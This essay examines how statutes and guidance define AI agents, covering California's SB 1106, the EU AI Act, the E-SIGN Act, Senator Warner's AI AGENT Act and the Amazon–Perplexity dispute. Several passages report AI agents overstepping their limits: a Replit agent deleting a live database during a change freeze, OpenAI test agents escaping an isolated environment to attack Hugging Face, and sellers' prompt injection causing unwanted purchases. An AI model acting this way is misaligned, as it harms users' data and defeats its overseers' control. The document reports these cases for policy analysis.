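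They also distinguished two meanings of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Their definition uses the first meaning, while the AI AGENT Act uses the second.

### The same abilities in recent guidance

The ISO/IEC terminology standard stays close to these older lists. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a specification from a standards partnership for connected devices, restates the standard's definition of an AI agent as something automated that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts in pursuit of its goals. FAME's *Artificial intelligence agent* (2025), part of a European taxonomy for automated transport, lists the same definition as the current consensus. A thermostat meets this definition if the temperature someone has set counts as its goal. The standard's very strict sense of autonomy does not exclude the thermostat, because an agent only has to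 be automated.

On February 13, 2026, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper on what people mean by "AI agent" and "agentic AI". It maps the features that existing definitions cite most often onto the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, the researchers reviewed 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs (typically actions), and most mentioned autonomy. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment came up often but not always. Only four mentioned data or input.

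A count like this shows what definitions have in common, not what separates agents from other software. All 18 sources include an objective and an output, but almost any useful program has both, so these two features exclude the least.

The blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* sets out the paper's definitions. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy. It works toward particular goals, uses tools "as needed", and adapts when its inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI usually means several coordinated agents that divide up the work and pursue complex objectives for long periods with little human supervision.

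The words "as needed" make tools optional, and a thermostat does adapt to changing inputs. Only the underlying definition of an AI system, which requires inference, seems to exclude the thermostat. The OECD's researchers clearly did not mean to include it. PPC Land reports that they distinguish autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals independently and reasoning over the long term. Their example of something that can operate independently without reasoning about goals, according to the same report, is a thermostat. But their definition of an AI agent requires a degree of autonomy and does not mention agency in this sense.

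In the general usage the OECD describes, a coding agent that works alone for a week is, oddly, an AI agent but not agentic AI. It becomes part of an agentic system once it hands some of the work to a second agent.

Osmond and Jego (2026), two postgraduate researchers, object to definitions of this kind in *Mind the Gap*. They surveyed eleven sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from several governments, an academic paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and identified four recurring errors. One is to treat the number of agents as the mark of agentic AI, as the EU's data protection supervisor and a European Commission report do. They argue that what matters is the loop in which a model runs. Software prompts the model for text, interprets the text as a command, carries it out and feeds the result back, repeating until the task is finished. A single model in such a loop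 with write access to a live database can do more harm than a dozen models that only exchange messages. This seems right, and it counts against any definition that requires several agents.

A second error, in their view, is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 risk management framework, described AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", in arrangements ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual, and did not define agentic AI separately. Singapore's 2020 model framework for AI governance also did not define agentic AI, but it used the category "human-out-of-the-loop" for systems whose decisions take effect without human oversight. That category would include both a thermostat and an unsupervised coding agent, but not a coding agent that needs approval for every step.

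Osmond and Jego overstate the point when they say that the loop makes a difference in kind and that talk of levels is therefore a mistake. The two coding agents run the same loop, one with a person in it and one without, so the loop cannot be used to tell them apart. A chatbot that looks up one web page before it answers has gone through the loop once. A drafter who wanted to exclude it would have to say how many rounds are enough, which is again a question of degree.

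Their third complaint concerns learning. The government of New South Wales, in Australia, describes an AI agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Most deployed agents don't do this, because their developers fix the model's parameters before release. What looks like memory is stored text that other software inserts into later prompts. If a court read the New South Wales wording as a list of requirements, most commercial agents would fall outside it.

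The last error is using words for human thought, such as "reason", "decide" and "judgment". Osmond and Jego argue that these words lead regulators to govern a model's supposed deliberations instead of the permissions developers give it. Their advice is useful for deciding where to place duties but hard to follow when writing a definition. Their own proposal requires a system to pursue goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which keeps much of the vocabulary they criticize. It also requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If a system must meet every requirement, the definition excludes agents that ignore their instructions, which are the agents regulators most need to reach.

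### California's attempt at a statute

These documents are mostly guidance, so their loose wording rarely does harm. California's SB 1106 would have put a definition of agentic AI into law. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill in February 2026, and the state Senate passed it 39–0. *SB 1106* (2026), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, said the bill would be the first federal or state law to define the term.

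California's Office of Emergency Services would only have had to consider agentic AI, as defined, in its recommendations about AI threats to critical infrastructure. The committee still examined the wording closely because it expected legislators to reuse the definition in other statutes. The state's general definition of AI took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 sections of California's codes.

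As amended on June 11, the bill defined agentic AI as "stochastic" artificial intelligence that is capable, alone or together with other agentic AI, of *all* of the following:

- (A) optimizing toward multistep or abstract objectives by dynamically breaking tasks down or delegating them;
- (B) controlling or executing actions or tasks, running code externally, using external tools, making purchases, or accessing accounts that require a login;
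- (C) "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or of its user or principal (the person it works for).

The text also excluded any system that can respond only to a user's direct prompts and instructions and does not have "network egress or shell access capability". Network egress means sending data out of a network, and a shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system.

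The June text reads like a description of a coding agent built on a language model. Franklin and Graesser suspected that definitions grow out of their authors' examples, and that suspicion would apply well here.

### What each word did

"Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in what the system does. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it gives "delete" a probability of 0.6, "move" 0.3 and "copy" 0.1. The surrounding software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities, but a developer can have it always take the most probable word, here "delete". The same input should then lead to the same output every time, and the developer can argue that the system is no longer stochastic, even though it has the same tools and can do the same damage.

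A regulator could defeat this trick by treating a system as stochastic if chance played any part in its training, but the term would then cover nearly all modern machine learning.

CAIDP objected to the word "stochastic" for a different reason. It argued that the word reflects how today's large language models work, while companies are already exploring designs that combine them with other techniques. An agent without randomness could be just as dangerous and still fall outside the law. Enforcement agencies would also have to establish how stochastic a system was before applying any duty to it.

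The word was also unnecessary for excluding simple software. The thermostat, the spreadsheet formula and the chess program all behave deterministically, but the June text would have excluded them anyway because none has the three listed abilities.

CAIDP next objected to the word "all", pointing out that a system that carries out tasks and uses outside services on its own would fall outside the definition if it could not also leave its network independently. The example is imperfect, since a system usually has to leave its network to reach an outside service, but the general point holds. CAIDP said that developers speak of "one or more hallmarks of agency to varying degrees". Some researchers would go further and replace the category with a scale, which *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) calls *agenticness*.

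Almost every program is capable of "executing actions or tasks", so ability (B) in the June list excluded hardly anything. Planning and network egress did most to narrow the definition, and egress was a poor test because it depended on where the software ran. A bank might install an agent on its own closed network, where it moves money between accounts with a tool that the bank's engineers wrote. That agent never leaves the network or opens a shell, so it lacks ability (C). If a vendor runs the same agent on its own servers and connects it to the bank, the agent has to leave the vendor's network to do its job, so it has ability (C).

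The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a different incident to show why agentic AI needs attention. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives. An agent confined to a single network could do the same if it had permission to change the database.

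The exclusion for systems that only answer prompts added nothing to the June text. It removed only systems with neither network egress nor shell access, which already fell outside the definition because they lacked ability (C). The drafters may have wanted to reassure the makers of ordinary chatbots, but a redundant exclusion can mislead, because courts tend to assume that every clause in a statute has an effect.

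### Three replacements

CAIDP proposed a definition that requires the AI to have "multiple coordinated AI agents" and at least one of several abilities. These abilities include planning and executing tasks toward a goal with minimal or no human intervention, optimizing toward multistep objectives (as in the June text), and controlling or executing actions or tasks. The 2022 chip rule has the same form, combining one required attribute with a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough.

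The requirement seems to come from the OECD's description of agentic AI. Without it, "controlling or executing actions or tasks" would cover a spam filter that moves a message to another folder. But the requirement also excludes every agent that works alone, so a developer could avoid the law by merging several agents into one. It is also unclear how to count agents. If the same model writes a plan and then checks it under a second set of instructions, some engineers would call that two agents and others one. CAIDP had criticized the June text because a system could fall outside it by lacking a single attribute, and CAIDP's own text has the same weakness.

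The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the June definition "neither simple nor broad". It thought an umbrella term should be both, because a business needs to know whether a law covers its product without investigating how the product works inside, and because legislators can narrow a broad definition for a particular statute more easily than they can widen a narrow one. The committee wanted the wording to depend on "what a system does, rather than how it does it". The definition it sketched covers an AI system made up of one or more agents that can, "autonomously or semi-autonomously", break down tasks, adjust when conditions change, and choose, direct or carry out actions in pursuit of complex objectives.

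The committee adopted a replacement that Cabaldon supplied instead of its own sketch, and the new text went into the bill on July 2. Under this text, an AI system is agentic if it can pursue abstract or multistep goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them", adjust its behavior in light of results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and act in the world. Acting in the world includes running code, using external tools, making purchases, accessing accounts that require a login, "or operating outside its own". The last phrase is incomplete, apparently because someone dropped a noun. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the official text with the same gap in both code sections where the definition appears.

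The table applies the four texts to the five test systems.

| System | June text | July text | CAIDP's text | Committee's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Spreadsheet formula | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, if it is stochastic and can leave its network or shell | Yes | Only if it works with other agents | Yes |
| Coding agent with approval | Yes, on the same conditions | Doubtful | Only if it works with other agents | Yes |

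All four keep out the three simple systems, so none of them is over-inclusive on this evidence. They differ on the coding agents.

The July text corrected most of what CAIDP had complained about. It dropped "stochastic" and turned network egress from a requirement into something like an example, so the bank's internal agent would count. But it introduced a new fault by making the adjustment of behavior without the user's consent part of the definition. In the June text, this was only something that agentic AI "may include". A coding agent that must get approval for each step waits for consent, so its developer could argue that the law does not apply.

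This argument has two answers. First, the agent revises its plan whenever a test fails, and nobody has to approve the new plan, only the next command. Second, the definition covers a system that "can" work without waiting, which includes any product whose user can switch the approvals off. The second answer is strong, but it doesn't apply to a product whose approval prompts can't be switched off. The committee's definition avoids this dispute by using the word "semi-autonomously".

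The exclusion also changed slightly in July. It applied to a system that "lacks network egress or shell access" and only responds to the user's direct prompts and instructions. Because the July definition no longer required egress, the exclusion could now have some effect. Nearly every agent starts work when someone gives it an instruction, so the bank or its vendor might argue that the internal agent only responds to instructions and has neither kind of access, though a court should reject this argument if the agent goes on to choose its own steps. The "or" in the exclusion is also ambiguous. Most readers would take it to mean that the system has neither kind of access, but a vendor whose agent has internet access and no shell could claim that lacking one is enough.

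The amended bill also added agentic AI to the inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that California state agencies use. The committee approved it 12–0, with no registered opposition. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then held it on August 13, 2026, according to GovBuddy.

### When no component has every ability

A developer can avoid a definition that requires several abilities at once by dividing those abilities among separate components. For example, one program could be a language model that writes commands but cannot run them. A second could be a short conventional script that cannot plan but can reach the internet and run any command it receives. Neither program meets the definition alone, but together they do everything that a coding agent does.

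The number of components a developer needs to split a system into to avoid a definition depends on how many of the listed attributes the definition requires. If it covers anything with at least k of n attributes, each component can have at most k − 1, so the developer needs at least n/(k − 1) components, rounded up (assuming that each attribute can sit in a single component). When any two of four attributes suffice, the developer needs four components. A conjunctive list requires all n attributes, so two components are always enough. Under a disjunctive list, splitting is useless because a component with even one attribute is covered. But such a list also covers the runner, a script of perhaps twenty lines that is harmless by itself.

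The June text partly addresses this problem by covering AI that has the three abilities "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". It still does not cover the planner and the runner. The runner is not agentic AI because it is not stochastic, so the planner is not working in conjunction with other agentic AI. If a second language model replaces the runner, the definition becomes circular. Each model is agentic if the other is, and the definition does not specify whether to start by assuming that both are or that neither is.

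Engineers also ordinarily split agents this way when they build them. In the loop that Osmond and Jego describe, the model only produces text, and conventional software turns the text into actions. If a regulator examined the parts of a typical coding agent one at a time, it might find no agent among them. Franklin and Graesser noticed something similar in 1996. In some layered designs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, so the whole can be an agent even though no single layer is. In other designs, each part is an agent too. Their example was Sumpy, a program that managed a computer's files and consisted of four smaller agents, one of which put the others to sleep when the machine was busy.

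The July text and the committee's sketch deal with splitting by defining an AI *system*, which may have many parts. That works when one company sells the planner and the runner together, but it is less clear when the parts come from different companies and the customer connects them. Osmond and Jego give the example of a business that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and lets it write to a customer database. The developer supplied a model that only produces text, and the business made it into an agent, perhaps without thinking of itself as an AI developer.

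A drafter could close the gap by counting the abilities of everything that works together toward a single goal, and by placing the duty on whoever connected the parts. But that rule would also cover an office worker who links a chatbot to the company's e-mail by ticking a box, and it would be unreasonable to treat that person like a software company. The duty should probably fall on the vendor if the vendor offered the connection as a feature, and on the customer only if the customer built it.

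### The EU's decision not to define agents

The EU has avoided these difficulties by having no separate category for agents. The European Commission's official guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains that people use the term inconsistently and for different kinds of product, and that the line between agents and other AI is unclear and still changing. The Commission also considers a new category unnecessary because the Act's existing definitions of general-purpose AI models and AI systems are sufficient to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface.

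*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the omission as deliberate. It says the legislators regulated AI systems rather than particular architectures so that they would not have to keep updating the definitions. The paper lists five features that distinguish agents: planning, calling external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things outside the system, and adapting to feedback. But it uses the list to explain where risks arise, and nothing in the Act depends on it.

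This lets the EU avoid several of the problems in SB 1106. Adding an approval prompt doesn't take a system outside the Act, because the Act's threshold for autonomy is low. A developer gains nothing by merging several agents into one, and there is no list of abilities to divide among components. A company could still dispute whether the customer or the vendor is the provider of the resulting system, but not whether the system is agentic.

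The decision moves the question of scope to the Act's second filter, which picks out high-risk uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Apart from safety components and certain regulated products, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. This test is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task, because it has no obvious intended use.

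Providers might exploit this by describing an agent as a general assistant. Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would make that difficult. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

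Even with honest descriptions, the second filter sorts agents by their field of work, not by their abilities. Nannini and colleagues map common types of agent to the rules that apply to them. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk. For a coding agent that writes programs, runs them and puts them into a test environment, they list only the transparency rules from the AI Act, although the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products may also apply. That result makes sense if the purpose is to prevent discrimination in hiring, but not if it is to control software that can do damage on a computer, because the Act's strictest duties don't cover coding agents, the clearest example of such software.

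Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's duties also fit agents badly. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, tested in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which depends on having a standard for judging each output right or wrong. Claude failed through a long series of decisions, many of which might have looked reasonable one at a time.

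This criticism concerns the duties, and defining agents would not by itself answer it. The EU could regulate long sequences of actions by any AI system without using the word "agent". But the rules would have to describe the systems they cover, so their drafters would face the same choices about planning, tools and consent that California's drafters did. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if they become necessary.

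## Agents defined by acting on someone's behalf

Definitions of agentic AI such as California's depend on what a program can do. But an agent in the legal sense is someone who acts for another with permission, as a travel agent does when booking a flight. A drafter can likewise define a software agent by its relation to a person.

The analogy is imperfect because in traditional American law only a person can be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Legislators who call software an agent therefore do not necessarily bring it under agency law.

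### Electronic agents

Congress borrowed the word "agent" in 2000 for the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN Act). The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or an "electronic or other automated means", used independently to initiate an action or to respond to electronic records or performances. (A performance is something a party does under a contract, such as paying.) The program or other means must do this "in whole or in part" without review or action by an individual at the time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, has almost the same definition but leaves out the words "at the time".

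The difference in wording between the E-SIGN Act and the UETA matters if a shop owner reads through the day's automatic orders every evening. Under the E-SIGN Act, the ordering program is an electronic agent because nobody reviewed the orders as they went out. Under the UETA, someone could argue that the evening check counts as review and that the program is therefore not an electronic agent.

An automatic e-mail reply fits the definition because it responds to an electronic record without anyone reading it first. A vending machine that takes a card payment and releases a drink also fits. Four of the five test systems fit: the thermostat, the spreadsheet formula, the chess program and the unsupervised coding agent. The fifth, the coding agent that needs approval for each step, might fit because it does part of its work between approvals.

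This definition has done little harm, even though it looks far too broad, because it has few legal consequences. Under the E-SIGN Act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Suppose a hardware store's program orders 500 boxes of screws whenever stock falls below 100, and the supplier's program accepts the order. If the store later regrets a purchase, it cannot escape the contract by arguing that no human agreed to it. It can still argue that the supplier lied about the screws or sent the wrong ones. The rule usually changes nothing for the automatic e-mail reply, because the reply forms no contract.

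The same definition can be harmless in one statute and expensive in another, because the total burden of over-inclusion is roughly the number of things wrongly covered multiplied by the burden on each. Suppose a definition wrongly covers ten million devices. If the only consequence is that contracts stay valid, the total burden is close to zero. If each device's owner must spend $20 to register it, the total is $200 million.

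Avoidance is not much of a problem here either, because a business that wants its automated contracts to be enforceable has no reason to fall outside the definition. Adding a human reviewer would only make the contracts harder to challenge.

The UETA also lets a customer undo a purchase made by mistake while dealing with an electronic agent, such as ordering 110 lamps instead of 11, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. These conditions keep the burden on sellers modest, and a seller can avoid it by adding a confirmation page.

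The requirement that the action be attributable to someone raises the hardest question. If a coding agent rents $40,000 of computing time that its user never wanted, the E-SIGN Act prevents the user from contesting the purchase solely because no human being made it, but it does not settle whether the purchase is attributable to the user. Congress could use a loose definition partly because it left that question to other law.

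### Permission as part of the definition

On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of a bill that would attach many more legal consequences to being an agent. The bill would let people use software of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the hope that independent agents could help people find the best deals and get past "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

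The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorized to interact with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year.

This definition does not mention planning, learning or tools. The draft defines artificial intelligence, using the general federal definition in section 9401(3), but a custodial user agent does not have to contain any AI. A short script that checks a price every morning qualifies if its user has given it the right kind of permission, but even the most capable coding agent does not qualify until a user authorizes it to deal with a large platform.

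Over-inclusion would be burdensome here because a custodial user agent must protect the user's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records of what it does. Nobody can waive these duties by contract. The agent's provider must also register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses the interfaces that platforms would have to maintain. The draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for their own benefit, so the hobbyist who wrote the kettle script would owe these duties only to themselves. The FTC could allow registration by self-attestation, which would reduce the paperwork but not the other duties.

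Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Like the draft, the bill uses the term "custodial user agent" and relies on the user's permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes these agents as "authorized representatives" that users designate, with registration and duties much like those in the draft.

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, explains the bill but describes agents differently. It presents an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings, acts on its own or by preset rules, and makes decisions to reach a given goal with little human supervision. A thermostat meets this description. The booklet has no legal force, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect the bill to cover agents that act for nobody and would overlook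 that it covers simple scripts that act for someone.

An attack in July 2026 shows the difference. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill as part of a larger package. The agents meet the booklet's description, but they were not custodial user agents, because no user had authorized them to deal with Hugging Face. Another bill in the package, on testing advanced models before release, fits that problem better.

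### What happens to an unauthorized agent

If the definition of an agent requires permission, a duty that applies only to agents who meet the definition does not apply to one acting without permission. Traffic law avoids this problem by defining drivers without reference to a license, so people who drive without one still have the duties of drivers.

How serious the gap is depends on how the agent came to lack permission.

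| Agent | Custodial user agent under the draft? | Provisions that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware using a stolen password | No | Identity checks, and hacking law outside the draft |
| Authorized shopping agent that ignores its spending limit | Probably | Duty to follow the user's directions |
| Agent whose user has withdrawn permission | Unclear | Platform's right to cut off access |
| Agent with sweeping permission that the user cannot withdraw | Probably not | No guaranteed access, and general consumer law |

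Malware is the easiest case. The draft directs the FTC to write rules ensuring that any request for access on a user's behalf is "verifiable", which should stop malware from posing as a user's agent at the new interfaces. The draft also preserves other federal privacy and security laws, so theft by malware remains punishable even though the definition excludes malware.

The shopping agent that overspends is harder to classify, because it arguably no longer acts in a "scope-limited" manner. The sensible reading is that a valid permission makes the program a custodial user agent, and a single act outside the permission does not change that. The draft forbids a custodial user agent to act against the user's directions, and nobody could ever break that rule if an agent stopped meeting the definition whenever it did so.

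The draft is unclear about whether a program remains a "custodial user agent" after the customer withdraws permission. The definition requires that an agent "is expressly authorized", and the present tense suggests that the program loses its status. But the clause on refusing access lets a platform block a "custodial user agent" after its customer has revoked consent, which implies that the program keeps its status. The second reading is better for users, because an agent that still holds their data should keep protecting it. A drafter could resolve the ambiguity by extending the duties to any agent that has received data under a permission, even if that permission has ended.

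The last case in the table lets providers avoid the duties by design. The definition requires every kind of limit, so a provider can escape it by dropping whichever is easiest to drop. If a provider asked for permission to do anything, indefinitely, and kept no record of the request, its agent would arguably fall outside the duties because the permission was so careless. The provider would give up guaranteed access to the platforms, and the FTC could still pursue it under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Whether that is enough to deter providers depends on how useful guaranteed access is.

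The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office explains that only registered agents would get access, to keep out malicious apps "masquerading as user-empowering software". Its example is the personality quiz that supplied Facebook data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The example fits the definition badly because the people who installed the quiz had agreed to install it, while most of the people whose data it collected were their friends, who had agreed to nothing. The draft's limits on using and sharing data address the main faults, which were what the app collected and where the data went, more directly than its permission requirement does.

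Other provisions only prepare for later rules. The draft would have an interagency group develop proposals on the harm that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the introduced bill does not allocate losses when an authenticated agent acts without authorization, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Its example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The user did give the agent permission to book a hotel, but the user and the hotel may disagree about what that permission covered.

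### The user or a separate visitor

Platforms also decide in their own contracts which software may visit them. Amazon's conditions of use have long excluded from a visitor's license "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". The word "similar" suggests that Amazon meant robots that collect data. A shopping agent collects some data because it has to read prices and descriptions, but its main job is to place orders, which Amazon normally wants people to do. Defining the excluded tools by data extraction would also wrongly cover a screen reader, which extracts the text of a page and reads it aloud to a blind customer.

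Amazon can choose not to object to screen readers, so the clause does little harm if the worst penalty is a closed account. It would do much more harm if breaking a website's terms were also a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court gave the risk of criminalizing such breaches as one reason for reading the federal hacking law narrowly.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued under federal and California hacking laws. It complained that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the assistant from a customer. A trial court granted a preliminary injunction, an order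 that applies while a case is pending, barring Comet from buying things on Amazon for users.

PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) frames the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as a question of who is visiting a website when an AI assistant browses it, the user or the software. If it is the user, Amazon has already let them in by accepting their password, but if it is Perplexity, the user's consent may not be enough.

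Amazon had a good precedent for the second view. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures broke the federal hacking law by continuing to enter the site through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission.

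On August 4, 2026, the same court nevertheless vacated the injunction. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of the hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

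Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This decision settled the injunction but not the lawsuit. The ruling concerned only hacking law, so a claim that a user or Perplexity had broken Amazon's conditions of use would raise different questions.

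Web practice gives some support for treating the software as the user. Engineers have called browsers "user agents" for decades, and when a browser fills in a customer's address at an online shop, people regard the customer, not the browser's maker, as the visitor. The assistant does more of the same work, using the customer's account and money.

The analogy weakens as the user makes fewer of the decisions. Someone who tells the assistant to buy a particular kettle has chosen the purchase, but someone who tells it to keep the kitchen stocked has left most of the choices to a model that Perplexity selected and can change. A seller can also hide instructions to the assistant in a product page (prompt injection), causing a purchase the user never wanted. In such cases, it is hardly accurate to say that the user clicked "buy". A platform therefore has good reason to want to know when software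 is present, even if the law treats the user as the visitor.

The AI AGENT Act would treat the agent as a separate visitor, with its own interface and duties, but one that acts "on the same terms as a user". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user, which is what Comet does. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes this omission more important, because a provider that can already reach Amazon through its customers' browsers has less reason to register for access through a separate interface, and so less to lose by wording its permissions to fall outside the definition.

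### Keeping AI systems out of "person"

A legislature can also ensure that software has no rights of its own. California's SB 1159 (2026) excludes AI systems from the definition of "person" in several statutes. Such an exclusion matters most where a statute gives a right to any person, as public records laws usually do.

Suppose a resident of a Californian city asks a chatbot to write a records request for the police department's overtime spending, then reads it and sends it. Excluding AI systems from the definition of "person" should make no difference, because she is the one making the request and the chatbot is only her writing tool. The right to request the records is hers regardless of who or what wrote the letter, so the city would be as wrong to refuse it for sounding artificial as to refuse one drafted by her lawyer.

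The answer is probably the same if she tells an agent to send the request every month and never looks at it again, since she still decided to ask. The answer is less clear if she asks the agent to find out why her street floods and it sends forty requests to nine public bodies in her name, because she chose the aim but not the requests. The exclusion clearly takes a right away only if an agent sends requests that nobody asked for, since no person is making them.

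A records clerk cannot easily tell these cases apart, because the e-mails may look identical and California does not generally require requesters to identify themselves or give a reason. The exclusion works, with almost no drawbacks, if its purpose is to prevent software from acquiring legal rights. But if it is meant to protect public offices from floods of automated requests, it misses most of them, since nearly all will come from someone's account. An agent's owner could also send requests through a company, which counts as a person under California's records law.

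Statutes also use "person" to impose duties. If a law forbids any person to destroy a public record, an AI system that falls outside the definition of "person" cannot be the offender, so a prosecutor has to connect the deletion to whoever ran the system. That is easy if someone ordered the deletion, but much harder if the law requires intent and an agent with permission to tidy a folder deleted the record unprompted.

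## Automated decisions and the human who reviews them

Some laws define an automated system by how much of a decision it takes over from a person. These laws mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, an apartment or a job interview. Whether the law covers a program then depends on what an employee does with its output, so a company can sometimes take the program out of scope by changing that employee's job.

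The four texts below range from narrow to broad. Article 22 is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Local Law 144 governs hiring tools in New York City. The other two are California's privacy regulations for businesses and a separate state statute that requires an inventory of the high-risk systems California's agencies use.

| Text | Wording | A tool falls outside if |
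|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "Solely" automated | A person has a real influence on the decision |
| Local Law 144 | "Substantially assist or replace" | Its score is not the only or heaviest criterion and overrules nothing |
| California privacy regulations | "Replace" or "substantially replace" | A competent person analyzes the output and can change the decision |
| California state inventory | "Assist or replace" | It does not even assist the person who decides |

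Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and a program scores each from 0 to 100. If the program rejects everyone below 70 and nobody looks at the results, all four wordings apply. If a recruiter reads every application alongside its score and then decides, only "assist or replace" certainly applies.

### "Solely" automated, and review in name only

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

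If "solely" is taken literally, the employer can easily avoid the rule. It could have a recruiter click "confirm" under each of 600 rejections, which takes an hour at six seconds each, and say that a human made every decision. The EU's data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

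The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on a risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. The ruling left Uber to prove that the review was real, which is sensible because a driver cannot see what happens inside the company.

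Competence and authority are not enough if the reviewer doesn't use them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way of paying doctors faster. The doctors reviewing the requests were qualified and could have decided otherwise, but they could not have weighed the medical details of a case in that time.

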